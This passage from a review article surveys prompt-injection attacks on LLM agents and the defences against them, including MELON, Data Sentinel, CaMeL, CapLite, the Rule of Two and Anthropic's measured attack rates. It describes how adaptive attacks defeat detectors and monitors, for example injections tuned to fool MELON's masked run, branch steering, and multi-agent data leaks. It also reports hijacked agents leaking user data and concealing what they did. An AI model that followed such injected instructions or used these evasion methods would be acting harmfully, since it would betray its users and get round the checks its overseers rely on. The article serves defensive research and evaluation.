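Nasr and colleagues used reinforcement learning to find text that switched a model between judging sentiment and detecting spam. The model did the attacker's task with over 80 percent accuracy, about as well as with no defence, and the detector missed the attack every time. The successful text presented the attacker's task as a new definition of the user's task, so the two did not obviously conflict.

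Early in the attacking model's training, its attacks on Data Sentinel failed badly. The model then found a few that partly worked and quickly improved them. A tester who stopped early would have reported that Data Sentinel had survived an adaptive attack.

Data Sentinel failed even though it generates fresh attacks during training, as Nasr and colleagues recommend. It probably failed because its simulated attacker was too limited. To save computing time, Liu and colleagues let the attacker optimise only one short part of the injected text, using the same part for every example, whereas real attackers can rewrite all of the text.

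### MELON

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, designed a defence for agents that use tools. It rests on a reasonable observation. An agent's next action normally depends on what the user asked for, but once an injection has hijacked the agent, the action depends mostly on the injected text. If A is the next action, T the user's task, H the agent's earlier actions and O the text its tools have returned, then after a successful attack

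P(A | T, H, O) ≈ P(A | O)

To check for this, the software runs the agent twice, once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a neutral task, such as summarising the text that the tools returned. Zhu and colleagues call the second of these the masked run. Summarising needs no tools, so if the agent tries to send an email in the masked run, it is probably following an instruction in that text. The software stops the agent if a tool call in one run is very similar to a call in the other. It also keeps a list of earlier calls from the masked run, because a hijacked agent may finish part of the user's task before it starts the attacker's.

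Zhu and colleagues tested four fixed attacks on AgentDojo. On average, these succeeded 16 percent of the time against GPT-4o with no defence and 0.24 percent with MELON. MELON's second run roughly doubles the cost of using the model, and the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 80 to 68 percent. MELON wrongly stopped nine of the 97 ordinary tasks. Zhu and colleagues argue that these weren't mistakes, since in each case the user had asked the agent to carry out instructions from an outside source without checking them. That is risky, but people do want agents to carry out the instructions in to-do lists.

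Of 66 attacks that MELON had missed, 73 percent were meant to put something in the agent's written answer, such as advice to make an expensive purchase. MELON checks only tool calls, so it can't catch this.

The title of the paper calls MELON a "provable" defence. The proof concerns a version with n masked runs, each using a different neutral task. Suppose that an attack gives an average similarity of μ between the normal and masked runs, that the software raises the alarm above a threshold θ, and that the runs make independent errors. If μ is above θ, the chance of missing the attack is at most

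exp(−2n(μ − θ)²)

With μ = 0.7, θ = 0.5 and 100 runs, this is about 3 in 10,000. The formula is correct, but an attacker can partly control μ. Text that affects the agent during the user's task but not during the neutral tasks makes the runs less similar, which lowers μ. Once μ falls below θ, the guarantee no longer applies, and adding runs makes the software more likely to miss the attack.

The search attack succeeded against MELON with Llama 3.3 70B in 76 percent of scenarios, even though the attacker had no explicit knowledge of the defence. The attack found injections that triggered the harmful action only in the normal run. When the researchers gave the attacker full knowledge of MELON's design, the rate rose to 95 percent.

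MELON may have been weaker in this retest than in Zhu and colleagues' own tests. With Llama, the fixed attack succeeded in 23 percent of scenarios, whereas none of Zhu and colleagues' four attacks had succeeded more than 3 percent of the time with that model. The two groups used different scenarios and perhaps slightly different versions of the software. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, MELON showed no such weakness against the fixed attack, which never succeeded, but the search attack succeeded in 89 percent of scenarios.

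*Locks Tested Without Burglars*, a workshop abstract from the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, reports that another group got past both defences using AI coding assistants such as Claude Code. The assistants read the code, worked out each defence's hidden assumptions and wrote attacks tailored to them, which raised attack success rates by up to 50 to 60 percent. An attacker may therefore not need much expertise to adapt to a defence whose code is public.

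Neither defence had been tested on images. Liu and colleagues left this to future work. Zhu and colleagues tried a benchmark for agents that process images but dropped it because the best image attacks available rarely succeeded even against undefended agents.

### People against software

Nasr and colleagues compared people with the search attack on 29 scenarios that both had attempted. In every scenario, at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69 percent of them. People also needed fewer attempts overall.

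The result compares a crowd, with up to about 500 people on a scenario, with a single run of the search, so it doesn't show how a typical person compares with the program. Several runs of the search would probably have done better. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75 percent, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search.

The contest is still a strong argument for human red-teaming, because the best attacker matters far more than the average one to a developer with a product to protect. Using software alone, the researchers would have recorded almost a third of these scenarios as safe when somebody could break them.

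The contest's success rates can also mislead. In one challenge, 9.3 percent of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash with no defence, and 23.8 percent succeeded when PromptGuard was protecting it. PromptGuard only blocks text, so it is very unlikely to have made the agent easier to attack. Contestants chose which challenges to attempt and how often, so the success rate depends heavily on who took part and how they spent their time. MELON seemed to make attacks harder for people, at least on the one pair of tasks they tried. With Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, the success rate fell from 11.1 to 0.4 percent. Across all the models in that challenge, people still found 69 injections that worked.

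The contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, which helped them improve their attempts. In the earlier LLMail-Inject contest, they couldn't see the assistant's replies, yet many succeeded. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge LLMail-Inject* (2025) quotes one of the overall winners, who would have liked to see the replies, arguing that a real attacker would practise on their own account first. This seems right for any product the public can sign up for.

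### The authors' four lessons

Nasr and colleagues' main lesson is that small, fixed tests can mislead. They say the defences that stop almost every attack in a public benchmark often turn out to be some of the easiest to beat with new ones. This may be because the designers, knowingly or not, built these defences around the benchmark.

The researchers also conclude that automated attacks are useful for exposing weak defences but can't certify a defence, since it may have survived only because the attack was poor. They warn developers against simply training defences to resist the paper's attacks, because that would recreate the original problem.

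The paper's third lesson is that people remain essential to testing. It recommends that companies give human testers full details of any defence in the system. It also says academic researchers should spend time trying to break their own defences by hand, because they know best where the weak points might be. They should also publish their code and make it easy for others to try attacks.

The last lesson is that the scoring of attacks can be unreliable. Researchers often use another model to judge whether an attack worked, and that model can be wrong or open to manipulation. In an early test of StruQ, researchers let the attacking model choose the word it had to make its target print. The attacking model repeated a word many times, which made the target likely to echo it. This earned a high score but revealed nothing about the defence. AgentDojo's scoring used ordinary code, which was more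 reliable but still made mistakes, and human judges had to settle appeals from contestants.

### How far the results reach

RPO and Circuit Breakers are defences against jailbreaks, so only the other ten results bear directly on prompt injection. The retest used only text attacks, so it didn't test whether the same kinds of defence do better with images. There is little reason to expect that they would, because images give attackers more possible inputs to search.

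Nasr and colleagues also left out systems such as CaMeL, in which the agent plans its actions before it reads any outside text. They expected their attacks to fail against these systems in most of the chosen scenarios, because the injection arrives too late to change the plan. They add that such systems suit only some tasks and make agents noticeably less useful. The results are therefore strong evidence about defences that rely on a model to recognise or resist an injection, but much weaker evidence about defences in general.

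*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar divide in a later test. An automated attacker tried to extract secrets over hundreds of rounds, and every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary code, which checked each answer for the secrets before the user saw it, prevented any leaks in 15,000 attacks. Looking for a known secret is much easier than deciding whether an email serves the user or an attacker, so the filter's success may not carry over to agents.

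Nasr and colleagues warn readers not to use their figures to rank the defences. They tested Data Sentinel on classifying short texts and MELON on agents, using different attackers and different measures of success, so a ten-point difference between the two would not show which defence is stronger.

Other tests have produced much lower attack success rates. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tried six adaptive attacks on several of the same defences, using a small open model, Qwen3-4B. On average, the attacks succeeded 32 percent of the time with no defence, 28 percent with spotlighting or Data Sentinel, 21 percent with MELON and 16 percent with sandwiching. PIGuard didn't help, with a rate of 34 percent. These averages understate the risk, because an attacker would choose whichever attack worked best. Against spotlighting, the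 best of the six succeeded 53 percent of the time. Sandwiching still roughly halved both the average success rate and that of the best attack. A defence that is nearly useless against a determined attacker may still be worth using against a less capable one, especially if it adds almost no overhead.

### Replies, and the decision to publish

The designers' later work broadly agrees with the retest's findings. Jinyuan Jia, one of the researchers behind Data Sentinel, helped build an automated attacker for testing defences. Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) used it in *PISmith* and found that leading defences remained vulnerable to adaptive attacks across 13 benchmarks.

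Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) have revised their paper, *Meta-SecAlign*, since releasing the model, and now describe their method as an initial step and not a solution. They report that attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 1.9 percent of the time, and that agents kept most of their ability to do ordinary work. But they tested fixed attacks and the gradient search GCG, a much weaker test than the one that produced the 96 percent. One of the designers, David Wagner, had broken ten image detectors with Carlini in 2017, so knowing the history evidently doesn't make adaptive testing easy.

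Nasr and colleagues acknowledged that criminals could misuse their automated attacks, but decided that keeping the attacks private would be more dangerous, because developers without strong public tests would keep releasing defences that only appeared to work. They noticed no completely new strategy among the attacks their search found, which suggests that publication gave skilled attackers little they didn't already have.

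The researchers who retested the twelve defences hope that stricter testing will eventually produce reliable ones. Willison, in *New prompt injection papers* (2025), didn't share that optimism because the twelve had failed so thoroughly, and he expected no reliable defence any time soon. Meta, which made PromptGuard and helped make Meta SecAlign, took a similar view that month. Its *Agents Rule of Two* treats reliable detection of prompt injection as an unsolved research problem, and advises developers to limit what an agent can do in the meantime.

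## 2025 to 2026: limiting what an injected instruction can do

Unlike most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues retested, Meta's advice is meant to limit what a hijacked model can do, on the assumption that some injections will succeed.

Limiting what an agent can do has a big advantage against attackers who adapt. If the agent may email only the user's contacts, rewording the attack won't get an email sent to anyone else, because ordinary software checks the recipient's address.

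The same rule also stops the agent from emailing a stranger when its user wants it to. The main question about these designs is therefore how much useful work they prevent.

### The Rule of Two

Meta advises that in any one session an agent should have at most two of the following properties:

- It processes content that an attacker could have written.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
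- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An email assistant normally has all three, and its developer can remove any one of them. The assistant could read only emails from trusted senders, work without access to real data, or send messages only to trusted recipients. The first option can still let in untrusted text, since a trusted sender may forward a stranger's email.

A developer can apply the rule without running any attacks, but many of the most useful agents need all three properties. An agent that follows the rule by browsing the web without any private data could still send spam, which Meta lists among the threats the rule doesn't address.

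### Asking the user to confirm

If an agent needs all three properties, Meta says a person should approve its actions or the developer should find another reliable check. Approval helps only if people look at what they approve. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, predicted that users would get into the habit of approving everything without reading it, and Meta also warns that a user may confirm blindly.

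Neither of them measured how often this happens. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, pointed out that Troy Hunt, a well-known security researcher, had fallen for a phishing email while jet-lagged. This is one case and didn't involve approving an agent's action, but it suggests that even experts can't be relied on to check every time.

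Asking for approval less often might help. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, suggest that an agent should read low-risk data freely, ask for a quick confirmation before it changes the user's own files, and get several approvals for payments and other irreversible actions. They didn't test whether people would check the remaining requests more carefully.

### The dual-model pattern

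In the same 2023 post, Willison proposed a design that relies less on the user. It has two language models and an ordinary program called the controller. The privileged model receives the user's request and chooses which tools to use, but never reads outside text. The quarantined model reads outside text but has no tools.

Suppose a user asks for a summary of their latest email. The privileged model sends the controller a command to fetch the email. The controller stores it under a label, such as $VAR1, and gives the privileged model only the label. The privileged model then requests a summary of $VAR1. The quarantined model writes the summary, and the controller stores it as $VAR2. The privileged model sends a command to show $VAR2 to the user. An injection in the email can corrupt the summary, but it can't make the assistant delete the user's emails, because the model that can delete emails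 never receives the injected text.

Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that lets outside text reach the privileged model would undo the protection.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues included the pattern in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents* (2025), a collection of designs that give up some of an agent's usefulness for security. Another of their patterns suits jobs that involve many documents, such as finding this month's invoices and sending them to the accounts department. As Willison explains, a separate model call examines each file and can answer only yes or no, and the system then sends the files marked yes. An injection in a file might cause that file to be sent to the accounts department, but it can't change the recipient or the decisions about other files.

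### CaMeL, step by step

In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti and colleagues, many of them at Google DeepMind, pointed out a gap in the dual-model pattern. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send a document to Bob, whose address is in the user's meeting notes. The quarantined model is responsible for finding the address, but if an attacker has edited the notes, it may return the attacker's address instead. The document then goes to the wrong person, even though the privileged model's plan hasn't changed.

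Their system, CaMeL, closes this gap by recording where each piece of data came from. Willison uses the example of a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in their last email and remind him about tomorrow's meeting. CaMeL handles this in four steps:

1. The privileged model sees only the request, and writes a short program in a restricted version of Python. The program fetches the email, extracts an address from it, and sends a reminder to that address.
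2. Software called an interpreter runs the program. To get the address, it passes the email to the quarantined model, which must return something in the form of an email address.
3. The interpreter tags every value with where it came from and who may read it. The email came from outside, so the address taken from it gets an outside tag too.
4. Before the interpreter sends the reminder, it runs a policy, which is a small function that allows or refuses the action. Here the policy requires a trusted recipient. If Bob's address is on the user's list of trusted addresses, the reminder goes out. Otherwise, the software can ask the user.

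The first two steps provide control-flow integrity, which means that outside text can't add actions to the program. The other two limit which data the program's actions can use.

CaMeL checks each action only when the program reaches it, so a program that breaks a rule in its last step may already have completed the earlier ones. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) added a check of the whole program before it runs. For example, if a company requires approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network, the check rejects any program that could skip the approval and gives the privileged model feedback on what to fix.

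### How many tasks CaMeL can still complete

Tallam and Miller give CaMeL's completion rate on the AgentDojo benchmark as 67 percent. This is weak evidence because they don't say which version of the CaMeL paper the figure comes from, their reference leads to a different paper, and they give no rate for an agent without CaMeL.

Other researchers have since tested CaMeL. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran it three times on each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. With GPT-5.2, CaMeL completed 67 percent of these runs when its policies were off and 38 percent when they were on. With MiMo-v2.5, the rates were 71 and 38 percent. The set of tasks is small, but CaMeL clearly completed far fewer runs with its policies on.

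How much these limits reduce an agent's ability to complete tasks may depend a lot on how the system handles exceptions. Garby and colleagues built a similar agent whose planner can mark specific outside data as trusted before anyone reads it, for instance when the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. With GPT-5.2, it completed 75 percent of runs while its checks were on.

*SecureClaw* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 AgentDojo tasks, though none of 629 attacks succeeded. The researchers were comparing CaMeL with their own system, so they had less reason to make it perform well. *MetaPermit* (2026) reports 5,581 test cases in which CaMeL stopped the attack but left the user's task unfinished. In 4,706 of these, the agent made at most two tool calls before it stopped. Some of CaMeL's low attack success rate may therefore be what Evtimov and colleagues called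 "security through incompetence", although its design would have blocked many of the attacks anyway.

CaMeL seems to reduce task completion less for stronger models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on a benchmark of professional tasks in which several agents work together. CaMeL reduced the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. These tests used no policies, so the reduction would probably be larger in a real product.

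The same researchers ran 949 fixed attacks on each model in a version of AgentDojo adapted for several agents. None succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, so this test can't show whether CaMeL would protect that model from stronger attacks.

### When the model writes its own rules

CaMeL needs the privileged model to write a working program. Some later systems also have the model write the rules that software enforces. In Progent, the model writes a list of permitted actions. In IPIGuard, it plans which tool calls to make and how they depend on each other. In DRIFT, it writes an expected sequence of actions and a checklist for their inputs.

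In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) tested these systems on 15 open models, most of them small enough to run on a personal computer. They ran 929 attacks on each model, or 13,935 in all. The table also includes their own system, CapLite.

| System | Ordinary tasks completed | Successful attacks | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4 percent | 2,322 | 28,000 |
| Progent | 43.8 percent | 676 | 63,400 |
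| IPIGuard | 40.1 percent | 435 | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | 35.7 percent | 214 | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | 24.9 percent | 20 | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 28.1 percent | 0 | 17,100 |

Attacks got through when a model wrote a bad list of permitted actions, whereas when it wrote a bad program for CaMeL, the program usually failed to run. Such failures happened 68 percent of the time with one model. As a result, CaMeL failed to complete many tasks, but its security suffered very little.

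In CapLite, fixed code makes the security decisions. The model lists the actions that will change something, such as payments and messages, before it reads any outside text. Let q be the user's request and G(q) the set of values stated in it. The software carries out an action only if every input a that determines whom or what it affects satisfies

a ∈ G(q)

or the user confirms it. If the user asks the agent to pay Anna £50, an injection can't change the recipient or the amount. But if Anna's account number appears only in an email, the agent has to ask. Xu and colleagues' tests had nobody to answer, so these tasks counted as failures.

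CapLite's zero attack success rate is more convincing than most, because it follows from the design and doesn't depend on which attacks the researchers chose. They also tried two attacks aimed specifically at CapLite, and none of the 272 attempts worked.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences with an attacker that sees only whether each attempt succeeds. On GPT-4o mini, five of the defences had kept the success rate of fixed attacks close to zero, but the adaptive attacker got past all of these except Progent. Xu and colleagues, however, found that fixed attacks got past Progent on 14 of their 15 models. A good result for a system of this kind on one model may not hold on another.

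### Why screens are harder

CaMeL's planner can write a program for email tools in advance because each tool's output is roughly predictable. On a screen, the right place to click depends on what the last click brought up, but the planner isn't shown the screen because an attacker may have written some of its content.

Policies are also harder to write. Software can check whether an agent may send a certain file to Bob, but a click at certain coordinates might log the user in, delete a file or open a malicious site, depending on what is on the screen.

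Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, adapted CaMeL to computer-use agents. The planner writes one long program before the agent sees anything, with branches for events such as a cookie notice appearing or a click failing. As the program runs, it uses a quarantined vision model to check the screen, for example to find a button or tell whether a page has loaded, and chooses a branch based on the results. The programs averaged 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about four branches on AgentDojo.

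Nothing on the screen can add a step to the program, whether text, a picture or an invisible pixel change. This is the same control-flow integrity that CaMeL provides for text. Foerster and colleagues left out CaMeL's policies because they don't suit clicks.

The protection greatly reduced the number of tasks the agent completed. Foerster and colleagues focused on the 109 automatically scored tasks in the OSWorld benchmark that an unprotected agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed. With the protection, the agent completed 28 percent of them on the first try, and 57 percent in at least one of five tries. They emphasise the second figure, but an agent could match it in practice only if something could pick out the successful attempt. On a real computer, the failed attempts might also do damage. The unprotected agent was limited to 15 steps and would have completed more tasks with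 a higher limit, so the true loss may be larger.

They also report that the protection raised the share of all OSWorld tasks completed by UI-TARS, a small open model, from 24.4 to 29.0 percent. But the 29.0 percent figure allows three tries per task. With only the first try counted, UI-TARS completed 22.0 percent, slightly fewer than without the protection.

The design is also vulnerable to what Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. An attacker can cause the vision model to give a wrong answer, so that the program takes the wrong branch or clicks in the wrong place, but can't add a step. In their tests, an advertisement that imitated a cookie notice got the agent to open the attacker's website. Comparing the screenshot with the page's code stopped this for one kind of advertisement but not for another. Attacks using small pixel changes worked even when a second model checked the first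 one's answers and the researchers accepted many false alarms.

These attackers knew the user's task and could roughly predict the program, but a real attacker might not know the task or be able to predict the program. Cookie notices are so common, however, that almost any program has to handle them, so that part is easy to guess. Making the agent transfer money would be harder because the attacker would need several false answers that are consistent with each other. A user could inspect the program before it runs, but few people would read 213 lines of code before letting an agent book a hotel.

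### What a guarantee leaves out

Any such guarantee applies only within the system that tracks the data. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One read a database of job applicants, one coordinated the work, and one sent messages. An injection in the database couldn't affect the first two agents' programs. But the coordinator included the database's text in its request to the third agent. The third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

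Passing outside data between agents through a separate channel stopped this. In the multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent of the time when each agent had its own CaMeL protection, and never with the separate channel.

Garby and colleagues found gaps in CaMeL's tracking even within a single agent. For example, a program may change a variable only if a secret condition is false. CaMeL doesn't tag the variable when the program skips the change, so the unchanged variable can reveal the secret. An attacker can't simply insert such code, because the planner never reads outside text. No attack succeeded in the runs that Garby and colleagues completed with CaMeL's policies on. But CaMeL has no mathematical proof that its tracking is complete. Garby and colleagues proved such a result for their own system, using software that checks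 proofs.

They also point out that a near-perfect score on AgentDojo is less impressive than it sounds. In 97 of the 144 banking attacks, the attacker needs an action that the user's task would never involve, so planning in advance usually stops these attacks, and only the other 47 really test the policies.

Some attacks don't need to add an action. Two of the 1,296 attacked runs of Garby and colleagues' own agent succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to make a payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The agent did what the user had asked, and only someone who knew what the bill should say could have noticed the problem. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeed much more often when the user lets the content determine the action. People often delegate work to an assistant because they don't want to spell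 out every detail.

Misleading content can also change an answer without triggering any forbidden action. Xu and colleagues state that CapLite doesn't protect the agent's final answer or the text of the messages it writes. They left 20 AgentDojo cases per model out of their attack success rate because the attacker in those cases only wanted a sentence to appear in the answer. Tallam and Miller point out that CaMeL has the same limit, so a summary could repeat an attacker's instruction to a person who then follows it.

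CaMeL would also have had nothing to block when Clusmann and colleagues hid instructions in pictures of cancers, because the user had asked for a description of the picture and the model gave one.

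## 2026: developers' own figures, and what happened when they were measured again

CaMeL and similar systems use ordinary software to limit what a hijacked agent can do. Anthropic relies more on training and detectors to protect its agents, and since late 2025 it has published detailed figures on how well these work. The figures are valuable because outsiders can rarely test a product as thoroughly as its developer. But the developer is also selling the product and chooses which attacks, scenarios and settings to report. In 2026 Anthropic published two sets of results for the same model less than six weeks apart, and the attack success rate in coding tests was almost five times higher in the second set.

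### About 1 percent in the browser

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that 1.4 percent of attacks succeeded against its browser extension running Claude Opus 4.5 with new safeguards. Anthropic also ran the same attacker against older models and older safeguards, which helps show where the improvement came from. The table gives the success rate for each.

| Model | No safeguards | Old safeguards | New safeguards |
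|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8 | 10.8 | 1.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0 | 11.1 | 2.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0 | 7.6 | 1.4 |

The safeguards Anthropic first shipped with the extension did very little. The new ones cut the attack success rate by 80 percent or more on every model, so they mattered more than the choice of model. They scan outside content for hidden text, manipulated images and deceptive buttons, and change how Claude behaves when they find something suspicious. Anthropic had improved both the detection and the response but didn't measure their effects separately.

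The attacker in this test was a program that tried and combined techniques already known to work. It could try another combination when one failed, but it was unlikely to invent a new kind of attack. Anthropic wrote in the same post that human researchers are consistently better than automated systems at finding creative attacks, so a skilled person would probably have succeeded more often.

Attacks on the same model succeeded more often in a test by the security company Gray Swan. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the success rate was 4.7 percent for a single strong attack, 33.6 percent for ten attempts and 63 percent for 100. Opus 4.5 still did better than Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, for which rates went as high as 92 percent. The two tests used different attacks and tasks, so their results don't contradict each other, but the 1.4 percent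 figure alone gives a poor idea of what a persistent attacker could do.

In a December 2025 post about hardening its ChatGPT Atlas browser, OpenAI acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

### Attackers that practise

Developers increasingly use automated red-teaming, in which software searches for attacks, both to train their models and to test them. One language model writes an injection, and the developer runs it against an agent in a simulated environment. If the agent follows the injection, the attacking model gets a reward, which makes it more likely to write similar injections. After many rounds, the developer can train the agent on the attacks that worked, rewarding it for sticking to the user's task, and then run the attacking model against the retrained agent.

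Anthropic says it trains Claude by putting prompt injections into simulated web pages and rewarding the model for recognising them and refusing to follow the instructions, even when they look authoritative or urgent.

As with adversarial training for image classifiers, the agent may learn to resist only the kinds of attack that the attacker manages to find.

Anthropic tests its models with an attacker called Shade, which Gray Swan built. Shade combines automated search, reinforcement learning and ideas from human testers. In the coding tests, Gray Swan trains it on 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models, then runs it unchanged against the newest models on the same scenarios, with 200 attempts at each.

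Shade has practised on the exact scenarios in the test and gets thousands of attempts. Anthropic reasonably calls this deliberately permissive, since a real attacker wouldn't know the details of the system and would risk being noticed after repeated attempts. But Shade doesn't get to practise on the model under test, so it falls short of the adaptive attack that Athalye and colleagues called for in 2018. A new model may therefore score better than the last one because it is harder to hijack, or only because the attacks suit the old model better.

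### One model, several very different rates

In February 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 gave attack success rates by setting and number of attempts, with and without safeguards. VentureBeat reported that in a constrained coding environment, none of 200 attempts worked, even without safeguards. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt worked 17.8 percent of the time. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6 percent without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them.

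The last two figures correspond to 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, the number of computer-use scenarios in Anthropic's later cards. If Anthropic used the same number in February, the safeguards protected three more scenarios. This is a useful improvement, but a patient attacker would still have succeeded in most of the scenarios.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published on July 24, covers coding, computer use and browsing. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded against four models without safeguards and, in brackets, the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. All four models used "thinking", Anthropic's term for reasoning before acting.

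| Model | Coding | Computer use | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03 (23 of 40) | 7.14 (7 of 14) | 31.5 (81 of 129) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56 (13 of 40) | 0.54 (1 of 14) | 3.70 (11 of 129) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31 (7 of 40) | 2.25 (4 of 14) | 0.93 (9 of 129) |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45 (8 of 40) | 0.82 (4 of 14) | 29.7 (71 of 129) |

Opus 5 did far better than Opus 4.8 in all three settings. Mythos 5 was among the hardest models to hijack in coding but did almost as badly as Opus 4.8 in the browser, so results from one setting are not enough to judge a model.

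The browser column also looks more favourable than it should beside the others, because the attacker had only 10 attempts in each browser scenario, compared with 200 in coding and computer use. With more attempts, the attacker would presumably have succeeded in more browser scenarios.

Even the effect of thinking depended on the setting. With Opus 4.8, thinking reduced the attack success rate from 17.44 to 7.03 percent in coding but raised it from 17.8 to 31.5 percent in the browser. A developer who turned thinking on in a browser agent because of the coding results would have made the agent easier to attack.

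Anthropic's detectors, which it calls probes, helped least in computer use. They cut the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 from 7.03 to 2.09 percent in coding, but only from 7.14 to 5.11 percent in computer use. The attacker broke eight computer-use scenarios with probes and seven without them, but that increase is probably due to chance.

After the computer-use scenarios, the browser scenarios are the most relevant to visual prompt injection. The attack appears in a screenshot in some of them and in the text of a page in others. Anthropic doesn't give separate rates for the two, so readers can't tell whether attacks in screenshots succeeded more often.

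### Auto mode and the headlines

The July results also include a stronger set of safeguards called auto mode, which has two layers. In the first, the probes inspect whatever a tool returns, such as a web page, and flag anything that looks like an injected instruction before the model acts on it. In the second, a classifier examines each action the model is about to take and blocks those that look dangerous.

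An attack on an agent in auto mode therefore has to get through three stages. Let M mean that the probes miss the injection, F that the model follows it, and A that the classifier allows the resulting action. Then, roughly,

P(success) = P(M) × P(F | M) × P(A | M, F)

With auto mode on, no browser attack succeeded against Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Mythos 5 in the 129 scenarios. One attempt succeeded against Opus 4.8, compared with about 400 when it had no safeguards.

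The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported the zero under a headline that seems to credit the model, but most of the credit belongs to the safeguards. Attackers broke 11 scenarios when Opus 5 had to resist on its own. Auto mode had done nearly as well with Opus 4.8 as with Opus 5, even though Opus 4.8 was very easy to hijack in the browser.

Anthropic itself was more cautious in the card, calling the prevention of prompt injection one of its highest priorities and warning that testing against a fixed set of known attacks can give a false sense of security.

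That warning also applies to the browser test. In July Anthropic called it an "internal adaptive evaluation". In September it dropped the word "adaptive" and explained that it had generated the attacks by testing against Claude Opus 4.7, then applied them to newer models. The attacks came from professional red-teamers, so they were probably good. But unless the July attacks had a different origin, nobody had designed them to beat Opus 5, let alone auto mode.

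Anthropic argues that an attack has to defeat both layers independently. The design is sensible because the two layers check different things, but their mistakes aren't necessarily independent, because the attacker chooses the injection. Someone who knows about both layers can look for an injection that the probes miss and that leads to an action the classifier classifies as normal. All three probabilities in the formula may be high for such an attack.

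Something similar seems to have happened with auto mode, the default in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code since mid-August. Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, describes a test commissioned by Anthropic in which an outside firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each and reported an attack success rate of 0.00 percent. Johann Rehberger, who had hijacked ChatGPT with an image in 2023, then tried an attack aimed at the product and succeeded roughly 60 to 80 percent of the time.

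Rehberger's sample was small and covered one attack, so it can't be used to estimate how often attacks on Claude Code succeed in general. It does show that 720 runs without a successful attack didn't rule out one that usually works. As Heaton explains, the attack never told the model to do anything harmful. The harm came from a series of steps that each seemed reasonable, so a detector of injected instructions would have very little to find.

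Anthropic's earlier cards included results from a live bug bounty, in which outsiders attacked its latest model directly. This is closer to what Rehberger did than testing with a stored set of attacks. The bounty for Opus 5 was still being set up when the July card came out.

Anthropic gave no false alarm rate with its auto mode results, so they don't show how much legitimate work the safeguards would block.

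### The Gray Swan benchmark

The Shade and browser tests compare Anthropic's models only with each other. To compare them with other companies' models, Anthropic uses the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, which Gray Swan built with help from Anthropic, other developers, the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI. This benchmark replaced an older Gray Swan one on which Claude models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases, so their scores differed little.

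The attacks come from public competitions in which people tried to hijack leading models. The attacker's goals include stealing private data, destroying files, taking over a system and making payments the user didn't intend. The damage is hard to undo, and the user may not find out in time, because a hijacked agent's replies may leave out what it did or give an innocent explanation for it.

Gray Swan removed duplicate entries and kept attacks that worked on several models. The version in the July card had 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, covering coding, computer use and other tools. The table shows the percentage chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts.

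| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9 |
| Muse Spark | 16.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9 |

A single attempt succeeded 3.1 percent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models. That is a higher success rate than attackers achieved with 15 attempts against Opus 5. GPT-5.6 Sol was barely more robust than GPT-5.5, so a newer model isn't always much safer.

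Anthropic helped to build the benchmark, and its models came first. The gap is probably too large for Anthropic's involvement to be the whole explanation. The test conditions didn't obviously favour Claude either. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards, while other companies' models ran through their public services, which may have had some.

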